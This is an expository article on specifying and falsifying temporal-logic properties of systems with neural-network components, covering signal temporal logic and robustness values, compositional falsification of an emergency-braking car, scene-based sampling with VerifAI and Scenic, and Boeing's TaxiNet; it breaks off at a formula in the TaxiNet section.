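# Temporal-logic analysis of end-to-end systems containing machine-learning components

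## What does it mean for a system with a learned component to satisfy a temporal-logic property?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how something behaves over time, for example that an event never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one condition lasts until another begins. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have used these languages to specify what a program or circuit must do and then check whether it does. Engineers later extended them to machines that move through the physical world. The newest extension is to machines with a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of programmed by hand. The most common example is a neural network that labels camera images.

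### The braking car as a closed loop

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, presented what they believed was the first method for finding violations of temporal-logic properties in such systems. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera photographs the road, and a deep neural network classifies each picture as showing an obstacle or not. A controller uses that result, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the accelerator and brakes. This changes the car's motion, which in turn changes the next picture, forming a *closed loop*.

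*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) models the loop as four components. The sensor turns the true state into an image. Perception (here the neural network) turns the image into an estimate of the state, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the command into a new true state. There are therefore two distances to distinguish, the real one and the one perception estimates.

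In a closed loop, the network's mistakes affect its later inputs. If the network misses the obstacle in one image, the car will be slightly closer to it and moving slightly faster at the next image than it would otherwise have been. The obstacle then fills more of the frame and may be easier to recognise, but the network may recognise it too late to help. Counting the network's errors on a fixed set of images does not measure these effects.

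To make exact statements about the loop, Dreossi and colleagues model all of it as a simulator, written $M=(S,U,sim)$. $S$ is the set of possible *states*; for the car, a state includes at least the speed and the distance from the obstacle. $U$ is the set of possible *inputs*, such as pedal angles and the pictures in front of the camera. The function $sim$ takes the state and the input at one time step and returns the state at the next. Pick a starting state and a sequence of inputs, apply $sim$ over and over, and the result is a *trace*:

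$$(t_0,s_0,u_0),\ (t_1,s_1,u_1),\ \dots,\ (t_n,s_n,u_n)$$

Inside the simulator, the network is a function from images to the labels 0 and 1. If we record only the distance, once a second, one trace of the car might be 20, 12, 7 and 6 metres.

### From "always" and "until" to signal temporal logic

The ancestor of the logics in this field is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. In LTL a trace is a sequence of separate moments, and at each moment a few basic statements ("there is an obstacle", "the brakes are on") are either true or false. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine statements about a single moment. Four further operators reach across moments:

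- $\mathbf{G}\,p$, "always $p$": $p$ holds now and at every later moment.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$, "eventually $p$": $p$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$, "$p$ until $q$": $q$ holds at some moment, and $p$ holds at every moment before that.
- $\mathbf{X}\,p$, "next $p$": $p$ holds at the very next moment.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\mathbf{G}(obstacle \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,brake)$ means that whenever there is an obstacle, the brakes are on one step later. Replacing $\mathbf{X}$ with $\mathbf{F}$ makes the formula much weaker, since a car that brakes an hour later also satisfies it. LTL can express a deadline by nesting "next" operators, but *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) points out that this gets cumbersome when the delays are long. LTL also has no numbers, so once the distance is replaced by the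 statement "the distance is above 5 metres", a gap of 5.1 metres and a gap of 50 look the same.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), from Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, removes both limitations. A *signal* is a quantity that has a value at every instant of a stretch of time, like a speedometer reading. STL formulas compare signals with constants, and the temporal operators carry explicit time intervals. Leaving out the operators that look into the past, the grammar that Bartocci and colleagues use is

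$$\varphi ::= p \ \mid\ x<c \ \mid\ x\le c \ \mid\ \neg\varphi \ \mid\ \varphi_1\vee\varphi_2 \ \mid\ \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi_2$$

where $p$ is a true-or-false signal, $x$ a numerical one, $c$ a constant and $I$ an interval of time. Everything else is shorthand. "Eventually within $I$" is $true\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi$, "always within $I$" is $\neg\mathbf{F}_I\neg\varphi$, and "the distance is above 5" is the negation of "the distance is at most 5". The operator "next" has gone, because in continuous time no instant comes next: between any two there is always another.

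The table gives the conditions under which a formula is true at time $t$. Its last column gives the *robustness value*, a number written $\rho$.

| Formula | True at time $t$ when | Robustness value at $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x<c$ | $x(t)$ is below $c$ | $c-x(t)$ |
| $x>c$ | $x(t)$ is above $c$ | $x(t)-c$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ | minus the value of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi\wedge\psi$ | both are true at $t$ | the smaller of the two values |
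| $\varphi\vee\psi$ | at least one is true at $t$ | the larger of the two values |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ in that span |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ in that span |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\psi$ | $\psi$ is true at some $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ at all times between $t$ and $t'$ | see below |

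For "until", the computation tries every candidate time $t'$, takes the weakest link for each, and keeps the best result:

$$\rho(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\psi,\,t)=\sup_{t'\in t+I}\min\Big\{\rho(\psi,t'),\ \inf_{t''\in(t,t')}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big\}$$

Here sup and inf are the largest and smallest values, or the limits a signal approaches without reaching. Definitions differ on whether the endpoints $t$ and $t'$ count, so "until" can have different values in two papers at a single instant. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

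### The robustness value

If a car's distance trace is 20, 12, 7 and 6 metres and the formula is "the distance is always above 5 metres", subtracting 5 from each sample gives 15, 7, 2 and 1. On sampled signals, "always" takes the minimum and "eventually" the maximum, as in the definition in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020). The trace's robustness value is therefore 1, which means it satisfies the property by a metre. If the last sample were 4 metres instead of 6, the minimum would be −1 and the trace would violate the property by a metre.

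Bartocci and colleagues give two facts that make this number useful. First, a trace satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is compatible with either result. For example, a car at 5 metres violates "above 5" and satisfies "at least 5", though both formulas have the value 0. Second, if a trace has value 1, any other trace whose distances differ from it by less than a metre at every instant also satisfies the formula.

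Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start from the idea of a tolerated shift, which is how far a signal can move and still satisfy a formula. They plot two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably, but a little bounded noise is enough to make the other violate it. A true-or-false verdict would rate the two alike. Fainekos and Pappas define the true margin as the distance from the signal to the nearest signal that violates the formula. Their recursive rules give a number that never overstates this margin.

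In the example above, the recorder did not measure the distance to the obstacle between samples. In the same work, Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a verdict on samples carries over to the continuous signal. The main condition is that the signal cannot change more between two samples than the robustness value allows. If the distance between car and obstacle changes by at most 10 metres per second and the recorder takes a sample every twentieth of a second, the distance can change by at most half a metre between samples, so a margin of one metre is enough. With one sample a second, the distance could change by 10 metres, and the same margin would be too small.

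For "the distance is always above 5 metres", the robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so a car whose distance drops to 6 metres once and a car that follows at 6 metres for an hour both score 1. Researchers have proposed variants that average over time, or that measure how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. The rules also compare quantities in different units, so the result depends on how the engineer scaled the signals. Suppose the property is "the distance stays above 5 metres until the speed is below 1 metre per second", and the car's speeds at the four samples are 10, 6, 3 and 0. The value is again 1, but it is now a margin of speed, which the rules have compared directly with margins of distance.

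In machine learning, "robustness" usually has a different meaning: a classifier's answer does not change when somebody alters the input slightly. *Certified robustness* is a guarantee that a prediction stays correct under every input change of bounded size. Dreossi and colleagues use "robustness" in both the STL and machine-learning senses within a few pages. Both involve a margin, but the STL value applies to one trace and one formula, while certified robustness applies to a predictor and its inputs. Neither determines the other. A trace may satisfy its formula by a margin of one metre even though a faint change in one image would have flipped the network's label, delayed the braking and produced a trace that differs by far more than a metre, so the margin would not guarantee the same verdict.

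### Safety, liveness and the horizon

"The distance is always above 5 metres" and "the car eventually stops" are different kinds of property, and the difference determines what a recording can show. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, which are the acceptable runs. A *safety* property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable. For example, once the distance has fallen to 4 metres, nothing the car does afterwards can make "always above 5 metres" true.

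A *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually, and any finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy it. However long the car has taken so far, it might still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the distance stays above 5 metres until the car stops" combines the safety property that the distance does not fall to 5 metres before the stop with the liveness property that the car does stop.

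A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, a parked car keeps its distance from a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead. So does a car that brakes hard at every shadow, which is a realistic result of image-classifier errors. A useful specification of a braking system therefore needs a second formula, either specifying when the car should not brake or requiring it to make progress.

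Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "the brakes eventually come on" into "the brakes come on within 2 seconds", which is a safety property because 2 seconds without braking are enough to show a violation. This is one practical reason to put intervals on the operators. The intervals also determine a formula's *horizon*, the length of trace needed to evaluate it. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) calculates the horizon by adding up the upper limits of nested operators and taking the largest such sum. For "at every time in the first 30 seconds, if there is an obstacle, the brakes come on within 2 seconds", the horizon is 32 seconds. In an electronics example from a later article by Maler and Ničković, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300, so an observer needs to watch for up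 to 900 time units to judge the response to one trigger.

An "always" with no upper time limit has an infinite horizon, so no recording is long enough to cover it. Bartocci and colleagues adopt a convention for finite traces, under which "always" passes if its condition has held throughout the recording, and "eventually" fails if its condition has not been met by the end. The convention is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on when the recording stopped. For example, if the recording stops while a car is 6 metres from a wall and still rolling towards it, "always above 5 metres" can pass.

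### From one trace to the whole system

All of this concerns a single trace. A *system* satisfies a property if all its traces do, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted sequence of inputs. For the simulator, we write this as $M\models\varphi$. Finding one trace that violates the property disproves this claim, but checking individual traces can prove it only if they cover all the cases.

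Tests will not cover every case for a car with a camera. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000\times 600\times 3}$ different values, a number with more than four million digits, and a trace contains a sequence of pictures. "Every trace" also includes only the traces that the model permits, so if the model contains only dry roads in daylight, it covers only traces under those conditions.

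Checking a given trace takes time proportional to its length, but proving that a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, as Bartocci and colleagues note, so no algorithm can answer every such question. Three kinds of work address this gap. *Falsification* searches for a run that violates the property, called a *counterexample*. *Verification* proves that no run of a given model violates it. *Monitoring* checks the property on a trace, either while the system runs or afterwards. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that, unlike verification, falsification gives no guarantee of correctness when it finds no counterexample.

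### Why the property covers the whole car

Nobody knows how to write a specification for the neural network itself, even though the network is the part that people worry about. A correct obstacle detector would have to answer "car" for exactly those grids of pixels that show a car, and there is no definition of a car in terms of pixels. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by the colour density of pixels.

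Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose specifying the "end-to-end" behaviour of the entire system, or at least of a part large enough to describe precisely, and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. For example, they argue that it is straightforward to write down the requirement that a vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, and the formula does not refer to machine learning. This is easier than specifying the component because a simulator lists each object with its coordinates, so the distance can be computed without defining what a car looks like.

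Regulators write requirements at this level too. Under the US standard for automatic emergency braking, the vehicle under test must not make contact, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. In STL that is roughly "the distance is always above 0" over the length of the test. The standard dates from 2024 and does not bind carmakers yet. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety agency proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

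A second argument for the system-level property is that the network's accuracy does not by itself determine whether the car avoids a collision. This would hold even if somebody found a definition of "car" in pixels. Many of the network's errors do not matter. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second. If the obstacle is 100 metres away and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car travels one more metre for each picture the network misses, so after one miss it still has ample room to stop. At 30 metres per second the same car needs about 56 metres. If the obstacle first comes into view at 40 metres, the car will hit it even if the network classifies every picture correctly.

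Dreossi and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. They consider two versions of the car, one whose classifier is always right and one whose classifier is always wrong, and work out the starting speeds and distances for which each version satisfies the property. They call the cases where the first succeeds and the second fails the *region of uncertainty*. In this region, the outcome depends on the quality of the real network. They then used the region to narrow the search for failures in braking experiments with real image classifiers. The definition assumes that constant error is the worst kind. This is plausible for a car with an obstacle straight ahead, since the car never brakes if its classifier is always wrong. In other control loops, a classifier that alternates between right and wrong might do more damage than one that is always wrong, and the region would then be too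 small.

The drawbacks of specifying the whole system are that the checker needs a model of the road, the weather and the other drivers as well as of the car, and that a violation doesn't show which component caused it. Seshia and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for tracing failures to their source, including counterfactual methods that test whether the collision would still have happened if the network's output had been correct. They also think an approximate specification at the network's interface is still useful for testing the network itself.

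The distance in "always above 5 metres" is the true distance, not the estimate that the perception system passes to the controller. If the formula referred to the estimate, the system could satisfy it until the car hit a wall that the network had failed to detect. In a simulator, the true distance is a state variable and can be read directly. On the road, the car has only its sensors, so anyone checking the formula there has to get the true distance from another source or use a substitute.

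## How can a property be falsified when the component reads images?

A simulator keeps the true distance as a state variable, so a program can compute the robustness value of any simulated run. Most falsification tools use this number to guide their search. They choose a starting state and an input signal, run the simulator, compute the robustness value of the trace, and then pick the next input with the aim of lowering it. Once the value drops below zero, the tool has a counterexample. The task is an optimisation problem:

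$$\min_{s_0,\,u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ w(s_0,u),\ 0\big)$$

Here $w(s_0,u)$ is the trace that the simulator produces from starting state $s_0$ under input $u$.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a small example in which a simulated car with an automatic gearbox starts from rest and its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. A throttle signal can have infinitely many shapes, so the paper describes it by seven values at evenly spaced times and the brake by three, and interpolates in between. The search is then over ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness value is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness value is about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

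The search can fail even when a counterexample exists. Robustness values come from nested minima and maxima over the output of a complicated simulator, so the function has kinks and many local minima where a search can get stuck. Better search methods help. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose the inputs, and on 14 of 21 benchmark properties their method needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. It is still a heuristic that searches over a short list of numbers.

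### Why a direct search fails on images

This kind of search is still possible when a component is learned. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition between falsification tools. One is a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, and another is a recurrent network that controls a steam condenser. Each of these models has a single input signal, which a tool can describe with a small number of values (three constant segments for the magnet, 20 for the condenser). None of the competition's models has a camera.

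With a camera, the input at each time step is a picture with 1.8 million colour values instead of a throttle position. Falsification is harder partly because this input is so large, and partly because the classifier in the braking car outputs only 0 or 1. A small change to a few pixels usually leaves the label, and therefore the braking and the robustness value, unchanged. The robustness function is flat over most of the image space, so the search has no slope to follow there.

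The picture must also match the state of the simulated world. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the camera's picture must show it at that distance. A tool that could choose any pixels could "falsify" the property at once by feeding the classifier a picture of an empty road, and we would learn nothing about the classifier from the resulting crash.

### Two imaginary classifiers

Dreossi and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the search in two. One tool analyses the car without images, another analyses the classifier on its own, and each tool's results narrow the other's search.

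The analysis of the car uses the two versions that define the region of uncertainty. The version with an always-right classifier, the *optimistic abstraction* $M^+$, needs no pictures, because the simulator knows whether there is an obstacle and can supply the correct label itself. The only inputs left are the starting speed and the starting distance, and the combinations for which the car satisfies the property form the *validity domain* $U^+_\varphi$. The version with an always-wrong classifier, the *pessimistic abstraction* $M^-$, has its own validity domain, $U^-_\varphi$. The region of uncertainty is what remains of $U^+_\varphi$ after subtracting $U^-_\varphi$:

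$$U_{rou}=U^+_\varphi\setminus U^-_\varphi$$

Outside this region, the method assumes that the classifier makes no difference. If the car fails even with perfect labels, the fault lies in the brakes, the controller or the starting conditions, and the algorithm still reports a violation. If the car passes even with a classifier that is always wrong, the method doesn't examine any images.

The second tool then searches the pictures that could arise inside the region for ones that the real classifier gets wrong. The last step puts the real classifier back into the full model and replays those cases. A misclassification counts as a counterexample only if the replayed run violates the property. This check prevents false alarms, because every reported crash has occurred in the simulator with the real classifier, however crude the earlier steps were.

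Dreossi and colleagues approximate the validity domains with Breach, a falsification tool by Donzé, which simulates a sample of starting conditions and estimates the boundary from the results. There is no general way to compute the domains exactly for black-box simulators.

### Searching scenes instead of pixels

The region of uncertainty still contains far too many pictures to test them all, so Dreossi and colleagues search an *abstract feature space*, whose dimensions are properties of the scene. Their main example is a desert highway with a single car, described by three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's position across the road, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. The point (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) is a bright one with the car far away on the right. A function $\gamma$ turns each point in this space into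 a picture for the classifier. VerifAI, a later toolkit from the same group, also searches over scenes.

The next question is which points to try. Random points tend to clump and leave gaps, so the method uses *low-discrepancy* sequences. The discrepancy of $m$ points compares, for every box $B$ inside the cube, the share of points that fall in the box with the box's volume, and takes the largest mismatch:

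$$D(X)=\sup_{B}\left|\frac{\#(X,B)}{m}-vol(B)\right|$$

The Halton sequence is one way to keep this number low. To get the $i$-th value, write $i$ in base 2, reverse the digits and put them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, with each new value falling in a gap left by the earlier ones. For several dimensions, each dimension uses a different prime as its base. The paper's other option is a lattice, a kind of slanted grid built from multiples of irrational numbers.

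The tool fits a simple approximation $\tilde f$ of the classifier to the sampled pictures and their labels by interpolating between the points. It tests $\tilde f$ on fresh samples and adds more points until the disagreement with the real network falls below a chosen threshold. This loop is not guaranteed to end, though Dreossi and colleagues report that it always did in practice. An engineer can use the approximation as a map of the cube to see where the errors cluster.

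They built such maps for AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, using 1,000 sample points for each. On 300 random test pictures, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet 26 times and with Inception-v3 52 times. AlexNet did well when the car was in either lane but often missed it in the middle of the road, which suggested a gap in its training pictures. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but they found one isolated error on the lattice, surrounded by correct answers.

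Errors in the approximation cannot produce a false counterexample, because the replay uses the real network. But they can cause the analysis to miss a real counterexample if the approximation gives the correct label at a point where the network is wrong and that point is never sampled.

### The Simulink braking study

The full method was tested on a model of a car's braking system in Simulink, a standard engineering simulator. A radar measures the distance to the obstacle up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on the camera and its classifier, and a detection puts the braking system into a warning mode. At closer range, the system can move to braking and finally to collision mitigation, which applies the brakes fully. The obstacle is stationary, the starting speed is between 0 and 40 miles per hour, and the starting distance is between 0 and 60 metres. The property is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(dist\le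 0)$, which means that the car never hits the obstacle.

Since the classifier matters only beyond 30 metres, the region of uncertainty lies entirely above that line. Dreossi and colleagues picked candidates from it and paired them with pictures that the AlexNet map marked as errors, such as a dim picture with the car in the middle of the road. They report these results:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness value | Result |
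|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no collision |

For this property, the robustness value is the smallest distance in the run. A value of −24.60 therefore means that the simulated car travelled 24.6 metres past the obstacle, because the model does not stop it on impact. The negative values mean the car collided, but they are a poor measure of how severe the collision would have been.

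To test whether the picture was responsible, the team kept the speed and distance the same and moved the obstacle sideways, to a position where the map predicted a correct label. The run from 27 mph and 45 metres then ended with a value of 9.09 instead of −23.86, and the run from 31 mph and 56 metres ended with 12.41 instead of −24.38. Both runs now ended in a safe stop instead of a crash, so the misclassification had caused the crashes.

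The missed picture was probably not the only cause. At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, a car that starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle needs a deceleration of only 2.1 metres per second squared to stop in time. Ordinary brakes can provide several times that, and the radar covers those 30 metres. The controller must have braked too late or too gently after the missed picture. Stopping distance alone also doesn't seem to explain the harmless cases. The car that started at 24 mph and 35 metres didn't crash, though it had less room than the car that started at 25 mph and 40 metres, which did. An engineer who attributed the −24.60 solely to AlexNet might retrain the network and leave a weak controller in place.

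The isolated Inception-v3 error does not affect whether the car collides. It occurs with the obstacle 4.88 metres away, where the car uses its radar and ignores the classifier. From that distance the car collides at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, regardless of what the network outputs. Testing the network alone would not have distinguished this error from ones that affect the outcome.

### The cow study

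In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Dreossi and colleagues added a study in Udacity's driving simulator. The car follows a fixed route, a small neural network labels each camera picture "cow" or "not cow", and a "cow" label triggers the brakes. They trained the network on 800 pictures from the simulator, and it correctly labeled 95% of another 200 test pictures.

The abstract space again had three dimensions: the cow's position up to 4 metres to either side, its rotation, and the strength of red in the picture. Sampling revealed a cluster of errors in one corner of this space and an isolated error elsewhere. In most simulations of the misclassified scenes, the car hit the cow, though the paper doesn't give a count.

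This study sampled the classifier directly, without using the optimistic and pessimistic abstractions, so it is evidence for searching scenes but not for the region of uncertainty. It also shows that 95% accuracy is a poor guide to how the car will behave. Ten errors give the same accuracy whether they are scattered or clustered in one corner, but if they are clustered, the network can keep missing the cow as the car approaches.

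All three networks are old (AlexNet dates from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015), and a current detector would make different mistakes. But the procedure needs only the classifier's labels, so it applies equally well to a newer network.

### When a mixture of right and wrong answers is worse

The region of uncertainty is based on the assumption that constant error is the worst case. In a follow-up, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) write only that they expect the optimistic validity domain to contain the pessimistic one. Even when it does, constant error may not be the worst case, because a real classifier is right at some moments and wrong at others.

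*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar braking car and shows that intuitions about which situation is safer can be wrong. In one example, the car updates once a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared when the obstacle is more than 11 metres away and at 10 metres per second squared when it is closer. If the car detects the obstacle half the time and starts 20 metres away, it avoids a collision with probability 0.5 at an initial speed of 9 metres per second, but 0.34 at 8. The faster car starts braking hard sooner because it reaches the 11-metre threshold earlier.

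The same braking rule gives a counterexample to the assumption behind the region of uncertainty. Suppose the car also has a radar that always detects the obstacle within 11 metres, so that the camera matters only beyond that. The car starts 30.5 metres away at 10 metres per second:

| Time | Camera always right | Camera always wrong | Right once, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30.5 m, 10 m/s | 30.5 m, 10 m/s | 30.5 m, 10 m/s |
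| 1 s | 20.5 m, 7 m/s | 20.5 m, 10 m/s | 20.5 m, 7 m/s |
| 2 s | 13.5 m, 4 m/s | 10.5 m, 10 m/s | 13.5 m, 7 m/s |
| 3 s | 9.5 m, 1 m/s | 0.5 m, stopped | 6.5 m, 7 m/s |
| 4 s | 8.5 m, stopped | 0.5 m, stopped | −0.5 m: collision |

The car stops short of the obstacle with either constant classifier, but it crashes when the classifier gives one correct answer followed by wrong ones. The early braking slows the car just enough that after two seconds it is still outside the 11 metres, so it travels for another second without braking. Both constant classifiers pass, so this starting point lies in both validity domains. The subtraction therefore removes it, and the method never samples a picture there.

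The example depends on the one-second steps. A controller that reacted at exactly 11 metres would stop the car in all three cases, and real controllers update many times a second. The example shows that the method can miss a failure, but not that it often does. Cleaveland and colleagues give some idea of how often such reversals happen. In a small model of their braking car, they checked 17 pairs of states in which one should be safer than the other. The expected order always held in 15 pairs. In the other two, it was reversed in a third to a half of the cases they enumerated, most likely because those states were close to a boundary where the controller changes its braking.

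Control theorists know a more general form of the effect. A system can be stable under each of two sets of rules alone and unstable when it switches between them, as *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains for simple linear systems. A car whose classifier alternates between correct and incorrect outputs is also a switching system of this kind.

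Real driving software has memory, which can lead to the same problem in another way. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path afresh, often as if she were standing still. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

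*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a similar weakness in a controlled experiment. The simulated car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. Both cases show that the order of the labels matters, which a pair of constant classifiers cannot capture. They do not prove that a mixture of correct and wrong labels is worse than constant error, since a car that never detected the vehicle ahead might do no better.

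The length of each run of missed detections also matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 simulation study, found that a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, provided each run was short. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on whether their errors occur singly or in a row.

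One repair is to replace the always-wrong classifier with one that may give any label at any moment, and to keep only the starting points that are safe under every sequence of labels. These points form the set $U^{\forall}_\varphi$. The corrected region is $U^+_\varphi\setminus U^{\forall}_\varphi$, which contains the original region and also the starting point in the table. This makes the search larger, since five seconds at ten pictures a second allow $2^{50}$ label sequences, about a thousand trillion. That is too many to try one by one, but the space is tiny compared with the space of images, and a falsifier can search it. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search of this kind, which looks directly for harmful perception errors in simulation. The search found sets of errors that score well on the usual perception metrics and still make the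 car break driving rules.

### What it means to find no counterexample

If the method finds no counterexample, we can firmly conclude only that none of the replayed runs violated the property. A thousand points in a three-dimensional cube are roughly a tenth of its width apart. In the Simulink study, the distance axis covers 200 metres, judging by the paper's pairs of coordinates and distances, so that spacing is about 20 metres. A small region of errors can easily fit between the samples, and the isolated Inception-v3 error shows that such regions exist.

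The search also covers only the scenes the engineer chose to describe. The desert highway has no rain, second car or lens glare, so sampling cannot reveal an error that needs one of these. A search that finds no error does not give a probability of failure, because the samples are spread evenly over the cube, unlike the scenes a car meets on the road.

Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove correctness for the systems they have in mind, which have complicated physics and parts whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They say their framework would become a verification method if it also had a verifier that can prove the property for the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the car, and a systematic way to refine the region of uncertainty until the analysis has covered all of it.

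The braking table shows that this recipe needs a further condition. At 30.5 metres and 10 metres per second, a verifier would prove both versions of the car safe and leave nothing to refine, but the car with mixed answers would still crash. The proof outside the region has to hold for every sequence of labels, unless the engineer can prove that a correct label never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one at any step. The always-wrong classifier would then be the worst case. Inside the region, the engineer would have to show that every picture the camera could take gets a label that keeps the car safe, which sampling can't establish, however evenly the points are spread.

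## What has falsification found in realistic systems, and do the failures occur outside the simulator?

The braking car was a small purpose-built model with three scene parameters. The group behind it later turned the method into VerifAI, a toolkit that works with many simulators. It takes a simulator that runs the system's own code, a description of the scenes to try, and a property (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). VerifAI then runs the usual falsification loop, with scenes as the inputs, and stores each result in a table. The properties are written in metric temporal logic, an older relative of STL that also puts time intervals on the operators. The formulas in this section mean the same in both logics.

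### Scenic and the samplers

VerifAI's users can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In a program for an aircraft on a runway, one line might be:

```
ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ (0, 2000), facing (-30, 30) deg
```

Each pair of numbers is a range from which Scenic draws a value uniformly at random. Each run of the program places the plane up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. A program can also position objects relative to each other and set conditions. Scenic discards any scene that breaks a condition and draws again.

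Dreossi and colleagues used Scenic to recreate an accident in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal crash there. A car turning left hit a self-driving car after two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden them from each other. Sampling variations of the cars' starting positions let the researchers work out how early a warning from a "smart intersection" would have to arrive to prevent the crash.

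Besides random and Halton sampling, which do not use earlier results, VerifAI has two *active* samplers that do. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes, then shifts the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness values before drawing the next batch. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how robustness depends on the scene and uses it to choose the next scene.

In one test in the robotics simulator Webots, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car started to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The sampler could vary the positions of the objects, the car's speed and reaction time, and the colour of the broken-down vehicle. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

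### The Boeing taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network estimates the *cross-track error* (CTE), which is the plane's sideways distance from the centreline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline, from each picture. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

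In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected TaxiNet to VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

Boeing's requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, or $\mathbf{G}(|CTE|\le 1.5)$. In many runs the plane started further away than that, so the team used a weaker formula:

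$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(|CTE|\le 1.5)$$

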